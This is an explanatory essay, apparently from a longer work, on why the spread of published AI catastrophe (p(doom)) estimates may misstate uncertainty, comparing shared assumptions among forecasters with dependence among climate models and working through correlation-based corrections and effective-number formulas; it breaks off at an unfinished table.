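# Shared assumptions and the spread of AI catastrophe estimates

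## What are AI catastrophe estimates, and what is their spread taken to show?

An AI catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause a defined disaster by a given date. An example is a 5 percent chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science (work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on the social network X that AI could kill all humans, and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quoted the post as evidence that the term had suddenly gone mainstream.

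To check such a figure, you need to know which disaster it covers and by when, but many published figures are vague about one or the other. Some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. The campaign group PauseAI warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that the time horizon is often missing.

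Estimates can also change meaning when people repeat them. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of "a catastrophic outcome" at 10 to 25 percent. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting studies, reports that he puts the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25 percent. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later restates it as "by 2030". Anyone who compares published figures is therefore partly comparing answers to different questions, which accounts for some of the spread.

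### How people arrive at a number

The most common method is individual judgement, in which someone who knows the subject weighs the arguments and names a figure. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, which first appeared in 2020, reviewed 66 sources that put numbers on threats to human survival. Of these, 45 percent, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument. They rated individual judgement "Very Low" for its handling of uncertainty, partly because few estimators had trained themselves to state their confidence accurately, although a few hours of practice helps most people. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, has put the risk at 10 to 20 percent, but told CNN, according to Axios, that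 anybody who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

A second method breaks the disaster into steps and multiplies. If catastrophe requires step A, then B, then C, its probability is

P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built the best-known chain of this kind for AI. It concerns systems with advanced capabilities that make plans and understand their strategic situation. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, set out its first four steps. Carlsmith gave a 65 percent chance that such systems will be possible and affordable by 2070, 80 percent that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them, and 40 percent that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do. He gave 65 percent to the fourth step, that some deployed systems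 will then seek power in this way with very large effects, on the order of a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 14 percent. Further steps, from costly damage to existential catastrophe, lower the total to 5 percent.

A chain makes the reasoning visible, so a critic can dispute one step without disputing the others. The answer is still subjective, because each input is a judgement. Adding ten percentage points to each of the four steps above raises the product from 14 to 25 percent, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 6 percent. Errors in separate steps partly cancel if they are unrelated, but they compound if one mistaken assumption runs through every step. Beard and colleagues describe an extreme case from another field, in which two sets of researchers estimated the chance that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic. Both used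 the same simple model, a laboratory infection followed by a failure of containment, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

The remaining method is to ask many people and combine their answers, usually by taking the median, which has half the answers above it and half below. A plain survey collects each person's answer once. In a panel, participants return to the question, often after seeing one another's reasons. In the Delphi method, for example, experts rate risks anonymously over several rounds and revise their ratings as they read their peers' reasoning. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a three-round panel on AI risk that ran in late 2025. Some organisers also recruit superforecasters, who are selected for their accurate record on short-range forecasting questions, mostly about politics and economics. All of these procedures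 refine judgement but still depend on it, because there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. The probabilities therefore express degrees of belief, and their quality depends on the evidence and arguments behind them.

### How far apart the estimates are

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, is at the top of the range. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives his estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe as 99 percent, while Axios gives it as 99.99 percent. Field places Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks and now founder of the company AMI Labs, at the bottom, writing that he holds the probability to be effectively zero. Axios quotes LeCun as saying that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", without a number. The published figures in Hadshar's compilation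 include one by Fodor of 0.0005 percent by 2120; the philosopher Toby Ord gives 10 percent over the same period for a somewhat broader kind of disaster. Elon Musk's estimate, around 20 percent, is close to Hinton's and Amodei's.

These are individuals' estimates, and the press quotes LeCun's and Yampolskiy's together because they are so far apart. Organised forecasting gives a steadier picture because everyone answers the same question.

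The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was the first large exercise of this sort. Its 169 participants, superforecasters and experts on various risks, forecast alone, then in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised. The organisers could not score forecasts for dates after 2030 against events in any useful time, so they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. They defined extinction by AI as AI reducing the world's population below 5,000. The median AI expert put the probability of this by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The two medians were a factor of eight apart after months of argument, with prizes for persuasive reasoning.

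After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI that can cheaply replace human labour of every kind) would arrive by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. The remaining sixfold gap suggests that most of the disagreement was about what would happen once such systems existed, rather than whether they would arrive. The starting figures differ from the headline ones because only some participants answered, including just 23 experts. The estimates are also dated. The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT appeared, and the institute later reported in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that both groups had underestimated AI progress.

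The best source for current views is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys by the same institute. Its members include computer scientists, economists and people from the technology industry, alongside superforecasters and a sample of the public. The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The institute posed the question under different assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers, while in the "rapid" one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow, 10 percent if it is rapid, and 5 percent with no scenario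 specified. The tenth wave, summarised in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered the benefits of AI, so the Wave 9 figures are still the latest.

The institute has also begun to collect forecasts from AI models. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) takes the median forecast of four leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The XPT, LEAP and AIRO all use nearly the same threshold of 10 percent of humanity, so their medians are comparable.

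| Who estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe killing about a tenth of humanity or more | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
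| AIRO, four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

When people answer the same question and their answers are reported as medians, the estimates range from 2 to 12 percent by the end of the century, a much narrower spread than the one between LeCun and Yampolskiy. The drop from 12 to 5 percent between the two groups of experts is weak evidence that anyone has become less worried, because the groups have different members. A median doesn't show how far individual answers fall on either side of it, and Yampolskiy's 99 percent would hardly change one. But individual estimates and medians give very different impressions of how much is in dispute, and a reader could take either as the measure of how little anyone knows.

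### From disagreement to uncertainty

Axios lists scattered figures and concludes that no one can accurately guess the odds of AI catastrophe. Shendruk goes further and treats p(doom) as a number without data behind it that readers should stop trusting. A forecaster or an official who needs a figure to plan with may draw the milder conclusion that the right answer probably lies within the range, likely near the middle, and that the width of the range shows how far off the middle might be.

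That last inference comes from settings where it is reasonable. When ten surveyors measure the same field separately, the scatter in their results is a fair guide to the size of their errors, because each surveyor's errors are independent of the others'. Some read a little high and others a little low, so the average is closer to the truth than most of the individual results. Statisticians would call the ten results an ensemble, meaning a set of estimates or models considered together, and the distance between its members the spread.

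Suppose instead that there are ten clocks in a house, and that the owner set all of them one morning from the clock in the hall, which was twelve minutes fast. Each has since drifted by up to a minute. At noon they read between 12:11 and 12:13. The spread is two minutes and the error is twelve. Averaging gives 12:12, and buying ninety more clocks and setting them from the hall clock gives 12:12 with more confidence. In symbols, each reading is

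reading = true time + shared error + own error.

The differences between the clocks contain only the last term. The middle term is the same for every clock and cancels when one reading is subtracted from another, so comparing clocks cannot reveal it. This is shared bias, an error common to every member of an ensemble, and neither the average nor the spread will show it. The broader condition is dependence, the degree to which estimates go wrong together because they share sources or assumptions. Dependence can be partial, as it would be if the owner had set six clocks from the hall and four from the radio.

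Beard and colleagues raise the same difficulty about surveys of experts. Pooling opinions improves accuracy if people judge independently and are each slightly more likely to be right than wrong, because their biases may then average out. But when a whole group shares a bias, or its members reinforce one another, a larger group can predict worse than a small one. Climate scientists found the same problem in their computer models, which share code and methods, so the spread of their results understates the uncertainty.

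The clocks are an imperfect picture of AI catastrophe estimates. A clock can be checked against the true time, but the nearest equivalent for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is the probability that a careful person would give on all the available evidence, and nobody can look that up. The clocks are also misleading because they agree closely, whereas estimates of AI risk run from almost nothing to near certainty. This makes dependence harder to argue for, but people who disagree that much could still be making just two or three mistakes between them. Field's survey of 111 AI experts found that their beliefs fell into two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. If most members of a cluster took their view from the same few arguments, the ensemble holds far fewer separate opinions than it has members, however far apart the clusters are.

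Even if the experts were perfectly independent, the spread of their central estimates would leave out each expert's own uncertainty. A forecaster who says 2040 for some milestone may regard anything from 2030 to 2070 as plausible, but that range is lost when an analyst records only 2040. The spread can therefore understate even the uncertainty the experts would admit to, before allowing for errors they all share.

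A single estimate of AI catastrophe, such as 5 percent, already expresses doubt about whether the disaster will happen. People want the spread of estimates to show how uncertain we should be about the risk itself, meaning how wrong the 5 percent could be. The spread can show this only to the extent that the estimators reached their numbers separately.

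## Why does the spread of climate models understate uncertainty?

Climate scientists can compare their models with decades of measurements and see whether the models go wrong in the same places, which people who estimate AI risk cannot do. A climate model is a computer program that divides the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice into a grid of cells and calculates how air, water and heat move between them. Models are often compared by their climate sensitivity, the eventual warming that follows a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air. *On the meaning of independence in climate science* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2017) reports a range of 2.1 to 4.4°C for one generation of models. Whether the true value could easily lie outside that range depends on how far the models share the same errors.

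### An ensemble of opportunity

Ranges like this come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which the World Climate Research Programme coordinates. CMIP sets standard experiments, such as a simulation of the recent past or an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide. Modelling centres run them and put the results in a shared archive. The project's third phase, CMIP3, supplied the projections for the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. CMIP5 and CMIP6 followed. The archive now holds results from more than 84 models from at least 43 institutions, according to *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues, 2026).

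Climate ensembles are made up of the models that research centres submit, and nobody selects them to cover the possible answers. *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (Knutti, Furrer and colleagues, 2009) describes how CMIP3 gathered 23 models from 16 institutions. The centres with the interest and resources took part, and most sent only the version they thought best. The ensemble is therefore a collection of best estimates, not a sample of everything a reasonable modeller might have built.

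Claudia Tebaldi and Reto Knutti called such a collection of models an "ensemble of opportunity" in 2007. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues consider that label optimistic in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (2019). Tebaldi and Knutti also gave a reason to expect the ensemble's range to be too narrow, which Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton quote in *What does it mean when climate models agree?* Scientists who are satisfied with a model rarely look for other settings that would fit the observations equally well but project a different future. Each version builds on the last, and modellers change only what obviously needs changing. Tebaldi and Knutti concluded that the ensemble's range probably covers "a minimum rather than the full range of uncertainty".

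Published AI catastrophe estimates are also an ensemble of opportunity. They come from people who chose to name a figure or accepted a survey invitation, and most give only their best estimate.

### What the models share

In the 1960s, four groups were trying to build realistic models of the global atmosphere. Pirtle and colleagues, drawing on the historian Paul Edwards, recount that later groups commonly began with a version of another group's program, and that graduate students or postdoctoral researchers from the original groups founded some of them. A few groups wrote their own programs, but this became rare as models grew more elaborate and harder to build from scratch.

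A modern climate model combines separate components for the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice, and a modelling centre can borrow any of them whole. Many centres use the same ocean component, NEMO. American, Canadian, British and Norwegian models all use the same scheme, McICA, to calculate how radiation passes through a cloudy sky.

Models can also share faults without sharing code. Clouds are much smaller than a grid cell, so a model has to represent their combined effect with an approximate formula, called a parameterisation. Two groups that use a formula from the same paper also inherit its weaknesses, even if each writes its own program. Modellers then tune the uncertain numbers in these formulas until the results fit observations, and different groups often use the same observations. Limited computing power also forces every group to use a fairly coarse grid, so all their models have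 trouble representing mountains or the upwelling of cold water along coasts.

Researchers have nevertheless treated agreement between models as a reason for confidence. In a rough survey of six leading climate journals since 1990, Pirtle and colleagues found 118 articles that did so. The reasoning goes back to the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The "lies" are models, which are all strictly false because they simplify. If several models with different simplifications reach the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any of the simplifications. This works only if the simplifications really are different. When 18 of 19 models projected a drier American Southwest, the strength of that evidence depended on how many separate lines of reasoning the 18 models contained.

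### Family trees

Comparing climate models' results is one way to find out which models are related. In work from 2011, which Knutti and others extended in 2013, Masson and Knutti compared the patterns of temperature and rainfall that models produce when nothing external disturbs the climate. They grouped the most similar models first, then joined the groups into a single tree. Abramowitz and colleagues report that the tree matched what was known of the models' origins, and that models with shared components tended to produce similar output.

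In 2018, Julien Boé recorded which atmosphere, ocean, land and sea-ice components each climate model used, and checked whether models with more components in common gave closer results. They did, and even a single shared component had a measurable effect. He used version numbers to judge whether components were the same, but these are a rough guide because modelling centres differ in how much they change a component before they issue a new version.

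The fullest tree is by Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*. From publications and the centres' own documents they traced the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP3, CMIP5 or CMIP6. They concentrated on the atmosphere, where the largest uncertainties about warming arise. The models came from 38 institutes or groups of institutes in 15 countries but belonged to only 14 families, each descended from one early program. (The count involves some judgement: Kuma and colleagues split one very large family in two because its branches had parted in the 1980s.)

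The families are also unequal in size. The top three supplied about 70 percent of the model runs in CMIP6, compared with 52 percent in CMIP5 and 50 percent in CMIP3. Kuma and colleagues attribute this largely to access to code. One of the big families descends from a program whose code is public, and another from a program that its owners license widely in Europe. Some programs with private code have hardly any descendants outside the centre that wrote them. So a model's share of the ensemble partly reflects how easy it was to copy, which is a poor guide to how likely it is to be right.

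### How many models are there really?

A family tree shows which models are related but not how much the relationships matter. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, tried to measure this for 24 models in CMIP3. They compared each model's simulation of the average climate of 1979 to 1999 with observations, for 35 quantities such as air temperature, rainfall, cloud cover, winds and the saltiness of the sea, in each of the four seasons. At every point on the map they subtracted the observed value from the simulated one and divided by the normal variation there, which put errors in rainfall and temperature on the same scale. This gave them a map of each model's errors for each quantity.

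The maps looked alike. For precipitation, Pennell and Reichler correlated each model's map with the average map for all 24, where 1 means identical patterns and 0 means no resemblance. The correlation was 0.81 for the most typical model and still 0.52 for the least typical. Pennell and Reichler then removed from every map the part that matched the average, to see whether the models had anything in common beyond that one error.

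They calculated an effective number of models from the remaining errors. This number would be 24 if those errors were unrelated and 1 if they were identical. They used two methods because there is no standard one. The first measures how closely the models' errors at one place correlate with their errors at a distant place. If only a few models are really different, chance correlations are stronger and more common. The second uses the correlations between every pair of models to calculate how many unrelated error patterns would carry the same information. The first method gave about 9 and the second about 7.5.

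These figures are averages for the northern hemisphere, and figures for single quantities ranged from about 3 to about 15. Adding more models contributed little new information. Twelve models held about three-quarters of the information in all 24, and by extrapolation a 25th would have added between 1 and 1.5 percent, compared with about 4 percent if the models had been independent.

When Pennell and Reichler kept the common error in, the second method gave an effective number of only three to four. (The first method subtracts the average automatically, so it can't be used for this comparison.) The higher figure is relevant to how varied the models are apart from the error they share, and the lower one to how similar they are with that error included.

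Near-copies explained surprisingly little of this similarity. Nine pairs of models had clearly related errors even after the common part was removed, and the models in each pair came from the same centre or shared code. Yet leaving out six of these models raised the effective number of models by less than 10 percent. Most of the similarity was spread across the whole ensemble, so removing the obvious duplicates leaves most of the dependence in place.

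Knutti and colleagues reached a compatible result with a simpler method. They averaged the simulated temperatures of more and more models and measured how far the average was from observations. The error of the average fell considerably up to about five models but hardly at all after ten. If the models' errors had been independent, it would have kept shrinking towards zero. With 22 models, it was two to three times larger than it would have been with independent errors. They calculated that about half of a typical model's error would remain even in an average of infinitely many models of the same quality.

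Both studies concern the present climate because it can be observed. Knutti and colleagues found that a model's skill at simulating today's climate is a poor guide to how much warming it projects. Pennell and Reichler thought it reasonable to suspect that models with similar errors also give too narrow a range of projections, but did not demonstrate it.

Sansom, Cummins and colleagues (2022) tested more directly how near-copies affect a projection. In *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature*, they combined CMIP5 models with observed temperatures to estimate the probability that the world will be more than 2°C above its pre-industrial temperature in 2100 under a moderate-emissions scenario. The probability was 0.85 with all 24 models that had the necessary data, but 0.72 with 13 models chosen to share few components.

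The full set of 24 models included extra variants of several models already in the smaller set of 13, and the overall effect was to shift the estimate towards more warming without changing the width of the range. The 90 percent range for warming between 1986–2005 and the last two decades of this century was 1.1 to 2.1°C with 13 models and 1.2 to 2.2°C with 24. Duplicates can therefore move the centre of an estimate without changing its stated uncertainty.

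### What an effective number leaves out

Annan and Hargreaves object to taking the effective number at face value. Suppose CMIP3 did contain eight independent models, each as likely to be too high as too low. The chance that all eight are too low would be 1 in 256 (one-half to the eighth power), and the chance that all eight are too high would be the same, so the truth would fall outside their range only once in 128 cases. We could then be more than 99 percent confident that the true climate sensitivity lies within the models' range of 2.1 to 4.4°C, and just as confident in their range for anything else they calculate. Annan and Hargreaves find this hard to believe of models with so many limitations in common.

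A shared bias violates the assumption that each model is as likely to err in one direction as in the other. The figure of about eight doesn't account for this bias, because the calculation removed the shared error before counting. Applied to the ten clocks in the house, which are all fast, the same calculation would find nearly ten effective clocks, because their small drifts are unrelated once it subtracts the average error. An effective number can correct for near-copies, but on its own it cannot measure how far the whole group is from the truth.

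Annan and Hargreaves propose calling two models independent if a researcher who already knows what the ensemble's outputs generally look like would not change their guess about one model after seeing the output of the other. They applied this definition to nine pairs of CMIP3 models, each pair from a single institute. Given one model's output and a set of unlabelled outputs, someone guessing at random assigns the right partner a probability of about 4 percent, while someone who favours the closest matches assigns it about 9 percent. Models from the same institute are therefore dependent, and the test measures how much.

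Most other pairs would probably pass as independent, but only in a limited sense. Annan and Hargreaves suggest assuming that such models are separate samples of what climate scientists collectively understand, though even this assumption is optimistic. The models are not separate measurements of the climate, so if the collective understanding is wrong somewhere, more samples will repeat the mistake.

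### When models ought to agree

Good climate models should resemble one another to some extent, because they all describe the same planet. For Abramowitz and colleagues, whether similarity is a fault depends on what observations can settle. Where measurements establish how a process works, every model should represent it in much the same way, as with the basic equations of fluid motion, and a model that differs is wrong. Variety is valuable where the evidence leaves several possibilities open, as it does for much of the behaviour of clouds. If all the models make the same choice there, their agreement hides a real uncertainty.

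It is hard to tell whether two models give similar results because one copied the other or because two groups separately found a good description of the climate, since both processes affect a model's output. In Annan and Hargreaves's data, a French model and an American one had unusually similar temperature patterns without any obvious connection. A rule that penalises similar output would mark both down, possibly because they are accurate. Shared code is better evidence of common ancestry, but as Kuma and colleagues point out, a centre may adopt another's code because it is good. A rule that penalises shared code would then discard justified agreement.

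For AI risk, this means that some agreement between forecasters should not count as dependence. Two forecasters who both accept a sound measurement of what current systems can do are not sharing a mistake. Dependence is a concern at the steps in their reasoning that no measurement has settled, where both may have taken the same assumption from the same source.

### Too narrow or too wide?

The evidence is mixed on whether the spread is too narrow in practice. Sansom and colleagues give an unusually clear example of an ensemble whose spread was far too narrow. They took 16 very simple climate models, each of which represents the Earth as three connected boxes that store heat and is designed to approximate one of the complex CMIP5 models. Each simple model had been fitted to a single experiment, an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide. They then used it to predict its complex counterpart's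 results for the past century and a half and for a future with moderate emissions.

If the simple models' uncertainty ranges had been correct, about 95 percent of the errors would have fallen within two standard deviations, but the temperature errors reached more than six. The errors were also in the same direction on average, because all 16 simple models had the same structure and left out the same processes, such as the loss of reflective ice as the world warms. The shared error was visible in this test because the complex models stood in for reality.

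Comparisons with real-world observations give less dramatic evidence. Knutti and colleagues found regions where averaging models barely reduced the error in temperature, and the largest errors were the hardest to reduce this way. Katzenberger and colleagues cite a 2020 evaluation in which CMIP6 models consistently made the coldest extremes at high latitudes too cold, with little improvement over CMIP5. Many models share these errors, which shows that the average can be wrong in a way that adding models won't fix. The errors don't show that observations lie outside the whole ensemble, since a few models may still have erred in the opposite direction.

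The spread of the models can also overstate uncertainty. For the same moderate-emissions scenario, Sansom and colleagues put the CMIP5 ensemble's 90 percent range for warming in 2100 at 1.6 to 4.0°C above pre-industrial levels. When they added 170 years of observed temperatures, the range narrowed to 1.7 to 2.9°C, because the hottest projections were hard to reconcile with the warming so far.

The method was tested by leaving out each model in turn, treating it as the real world and trying to predict its future from its past. The method did well, but each stand-in world came from the same ensemble, so the test could not reveal a fault that all the models share and the real climate lacks.

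Several CMIP6 models had a climate sensitivity well above the range the IPCC had estimated from multiple kinds of evidence. The average rose from 3.30°C in CMIP5 to 3.78°C, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, rose from 0.73 to 1.06°C. These increases made it seem that climate scientists had become more worried and less certain.

Kuma and colleagues found that much of the change in the average could come from which models were included. When they gave each code family equal weight and divided that weight among its models, the gap between the two generations fell from 0.47 to 0.06°C. One family of closely related British-derived models, all more sensitive than average, had several members in CMIP6. The result is only suggestive, because the same weighting widened the gap in another quantity, the initial push that extra carbon dioxide gives the climate. The IPCC stopped relying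 on a simple average of models for climate sensitivity in its sixth report.

Dependence between models makes their spread an unreliable guide to the likely error, but it doesn't always make the range too narrow. The spread omits any mistake that all the models make, which encourages overconfidence. It can also be too wide if it includes models that observations would rule out, or an extreme family that happens to have many members. In climate science, measurements can help correct the second problem. Estimates of AI catastrophe have no comparable record to check them against, so a wide spread may have both faults.

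### The 2026 guidance

In May 2026, Katzenberger and colleagues published guidelines for choosing which climate models to combine. They suggest using at least five, because several unrelated studies found that error falls steeply up to about that number and slowly afterwards. This minimum helps reduce random error but not errors the models share, which make up much of the error that remains once the decline slows.

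Beyond five models, they advise that each new one should be at least partly independent of those already in the set, because otherwise it gives one model extra weight. This can easily happen because a centre may submit the same model at high and low resolution, or with and without changing vegetation. They recommend checking both code and output for related models, since each can reveal similarities that the other misses. CMIP6 made this easier by requiring centres to document their models more fully. Researchers should also report how every available model performs before they rank, weight or drop any, so that readers can see how the selection affected the result.

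The guidelines say that researchers should ask whether an ensemble's spread is realistic, even though they can answer only in part. By their account, a range may be too narrow if the models are built alike, fit past observations too closely, or all leave out some uncertain process. It may be too wide if modellers have made poor use of observations, or if the models have large structural errors of many different kinds.

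## How much does dependence narrow a range?

A shared error narrows the spread of an ensemble by an amount that depends on the correlation between its members' errors, usually written r. When r is 0, learning that one estimate is too high doesn't make it more likely that the others are, while at r = 1 every estimate is wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

### Recovering the full variance

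Jewson and Hawkins (2018), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, worked out a correction for climate models. It follows from the same kind of equation as the one for the ten clocks:

estimate = centre + shared part + own part.

The variance of an estimate, σ², is its average squared distance from the centre, and the standard deviation, σ, is the square root of the variance. If every pair of estimates has correlation r, the shared part supplies a fraction r of the variance and the own part supplies the rest:

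σ² = rσ² + (1 − r)σ².

Nobody can see the centre, so an analyst measures the spread around the average of the estimates instead. The shared part cancels, as it did for the clocks, and the observed variance is about (1 − r)σ². Dividing by (1 − r) recovers the full variance:

σ² = observed variance ÷ (1 − r).

Jewson and Hawkins derived this result by maximum likelihood, which means finding the σ that makes the observed estimates most probable. They gave every pair of estimates the same correlation, r. The likelihood then contains one term with the squared deviations from the average and another with the sum of the deviations. Deviations from an average add up to zero, so the second term disappears, leaving the formula above.

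When r is 0, the formula gives the ordinary variance. The variance doubles at r = 0.5 and quadruples at r = 0.75, so the standard deviation grows by factors of 1.4 and 2. As r approaches 1, the correction grows without limit, because perfect copies contain no information about how wrong the original might be.

Jewson and Hawkins applied the formula to 15 CMIP3 models' projections of temperature in the United Kingdom this century. They also tried a version that widened only the differences between the models and left natural variability, the climate's own ups and downs, unchanged. Warm years in one model aren't expected to coincide with warm years in another, so this part of the spread needs no correction. For the same r, this version gave a narrower range than the first.

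### Five estimates in log-odds

Suppose five people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1, 10, 50, 90 and 99 percent. The average is 50 percent and the standard deviation is 40 percentage points. With r = 0.75, the correction doubles the standard deviation to 80 points. The range within one standard deviation of the average then runs from −30 to 130 percent, which is impossible for a probability.

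Log-odds avoid this problem. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at 50 percent and has no limit in either direction. The five estimates become −4.60, −2.20, 0, 2.20 and 4.60. Their average is zero and their squares add up to 51.9, so the variance is 51.9/5, or 10.4, and the standard deviation is 3.22. The points one standard deviation either side of the average, −3.22 and 3.22, convert back to probabilities of 3.8 and 96.2 percent.

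| Assumed correlation | Standard deviation in log-odds | One standard deviation below the mean | One standard deviation above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 4.56 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 6.44 | 0.16% | 99.84% |

The range grows by only a few percentage points because it already covered nearly the whole scale. But the lower end falls from about 1 in 26 to about 1 in 630, which would be a large change in any other risk estimate.

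### Where does r come from?

The correction assumes that the estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around a common centre, and that every pair is equally correlated. Jewson and Hawkins expected the second assumption to be wrong in detail, since some climate models are more alike than others. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI risk if opinions form two clusters, as Field found. The formula also treats the estimates as samples from the range of probabilities that the evidence could support, which is a generous assumption because they come from whoever happened to give a figure.

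The correction doesn't move the centre, either. If a shared assumption pushes everyone's estimate upwards, the right fix is to lower the centre, and widening the range on both sides is a poor substitute. The starting variance is also rough, because it comes from only five estimates. Many statisticians would divide by four instead of five with such a small sample, which would make the uncorrected range 2.7 to 97.3 percent.

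But the main difficulty is choosing r. You would expect an observed variance of 10.4 from independent estimates with a full variance of 10.4, from estimates with a correlation of 0.5 and a full variance of 20.8, or from estimates with a correlation of 0.75 and a full variance of 41.5. The five numbers are identical in all three cases, so you can't work out from their spread which case is right.

Jewson and Hawkins said they had no real idea what the correlation r should be for climate models and thought it might be as high as 0.99, which would multiply the standard deviation by ten. They acknowledged that they had replaced an arbitrary widening of the range with an arbitrary choice of correlation. I still think this is progress, because someone who says "r = 0.5" has made a claim about how much the estimates share, and other people can dispute it.

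To measure r, you have to see the same estimators make errors repeatedly. Jewson and Hawkins sketched how climate scientists could do this. They would tune each model on data up to 1980, then up to 1985, and so on to 2005, each time having it forecast the years up to 2010. Comparing the forecasts with weather records would show how strongly the models' errors were correlated. There would be only six forecasts at a range of five years and fewer at longer ranges, so the estimates of r would be very poor. For AI catastrophe, there are no forecasts that have been checked against outcomes, and the nearest substitute is to check forecasts of smaller, earlier developments.

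### What is another opinion worth?

Dependence also limits how much an average can improve as more people join. Averaging n estimates leaves the shared part untouched, with its variance of rσ². The own parts partly cancel, and their variance falls to (1 − r)σ²/n. The error of the average therefore has variance

σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n].

An average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number, the number of independent estimates that would be as accurate together as the n dependent ones:

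m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

However large n becomes, m never exceeds 1/r. At r = 0.5, five estimates are worth 1.7 independent ones, 20 are worth 1.9, and a thousand are worth just under 2. Clemen and Winkler derived limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) and described them as "remarkably low". In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), Morrison and Schmittlein found that one more correlated expert usually adds very little, a result they called surprising.

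The same limit holds for language models. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies the formula to committees of evaluators, including juries of language models that grade other systems' work. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which different language models made correlated errors, and the correlation was stronger among more capable models.

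Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* collects some measurements of r among human experts. In one study, 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many advertising pages it would sell each year. The average correlation between pairs of forecasters was 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

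With r = 0.60, the formula treats the 13 people at *Time* as equivalent to 1.6 independent forecasters. That number is too low, because r should be the correlation between their errors. The 0.60 measures how closely their forecasts agreed, and part of that agreement presumably came from people correctly predicting which years would be good.

Because r limits the average so strongly, it matters who joins the group. Broomell and Budescu describe Robin Hogarth's 1978 finding that a new expert who lowers the group's average correlation can be worth more than one with a better individual record. Recruiting a tenth specialist from the same school of thought may therefore help less than recruiting a weaker forecaster who reasons differently.

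### A different formula gives a different number

The figure of about 7.5 that Pennell and Reichler found for 24 climate models came from another formula. It starts from the table of correlations between every pair of models. A standard calculation breaks the table down into n unrelated patterns and gives each a number, called an eigenvalue, for how much of the total variation it accounts for. The effective number is

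(sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues).

It runs from 1, if a single pattern accounts for everything, to n, if all the patterns matter equally.

When every pair has the same correlation r, one eigenvalue is 1 + (n − 1)r and the other n − 1 eigenvalues are each 1 − r. They add up to n, and their squares add up to n + n(n − 1)r². The formula then simplifies to

n / [1 + (n − 1)r²].

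The only change from the formula for an average is that r is squared. Since r is less than 1, squaring makes it smaller and the effective number larger.

| Correlation | 20 estimates, formula for an average | Its ceiling | 20 estimates, eigenvalue formula | Its ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
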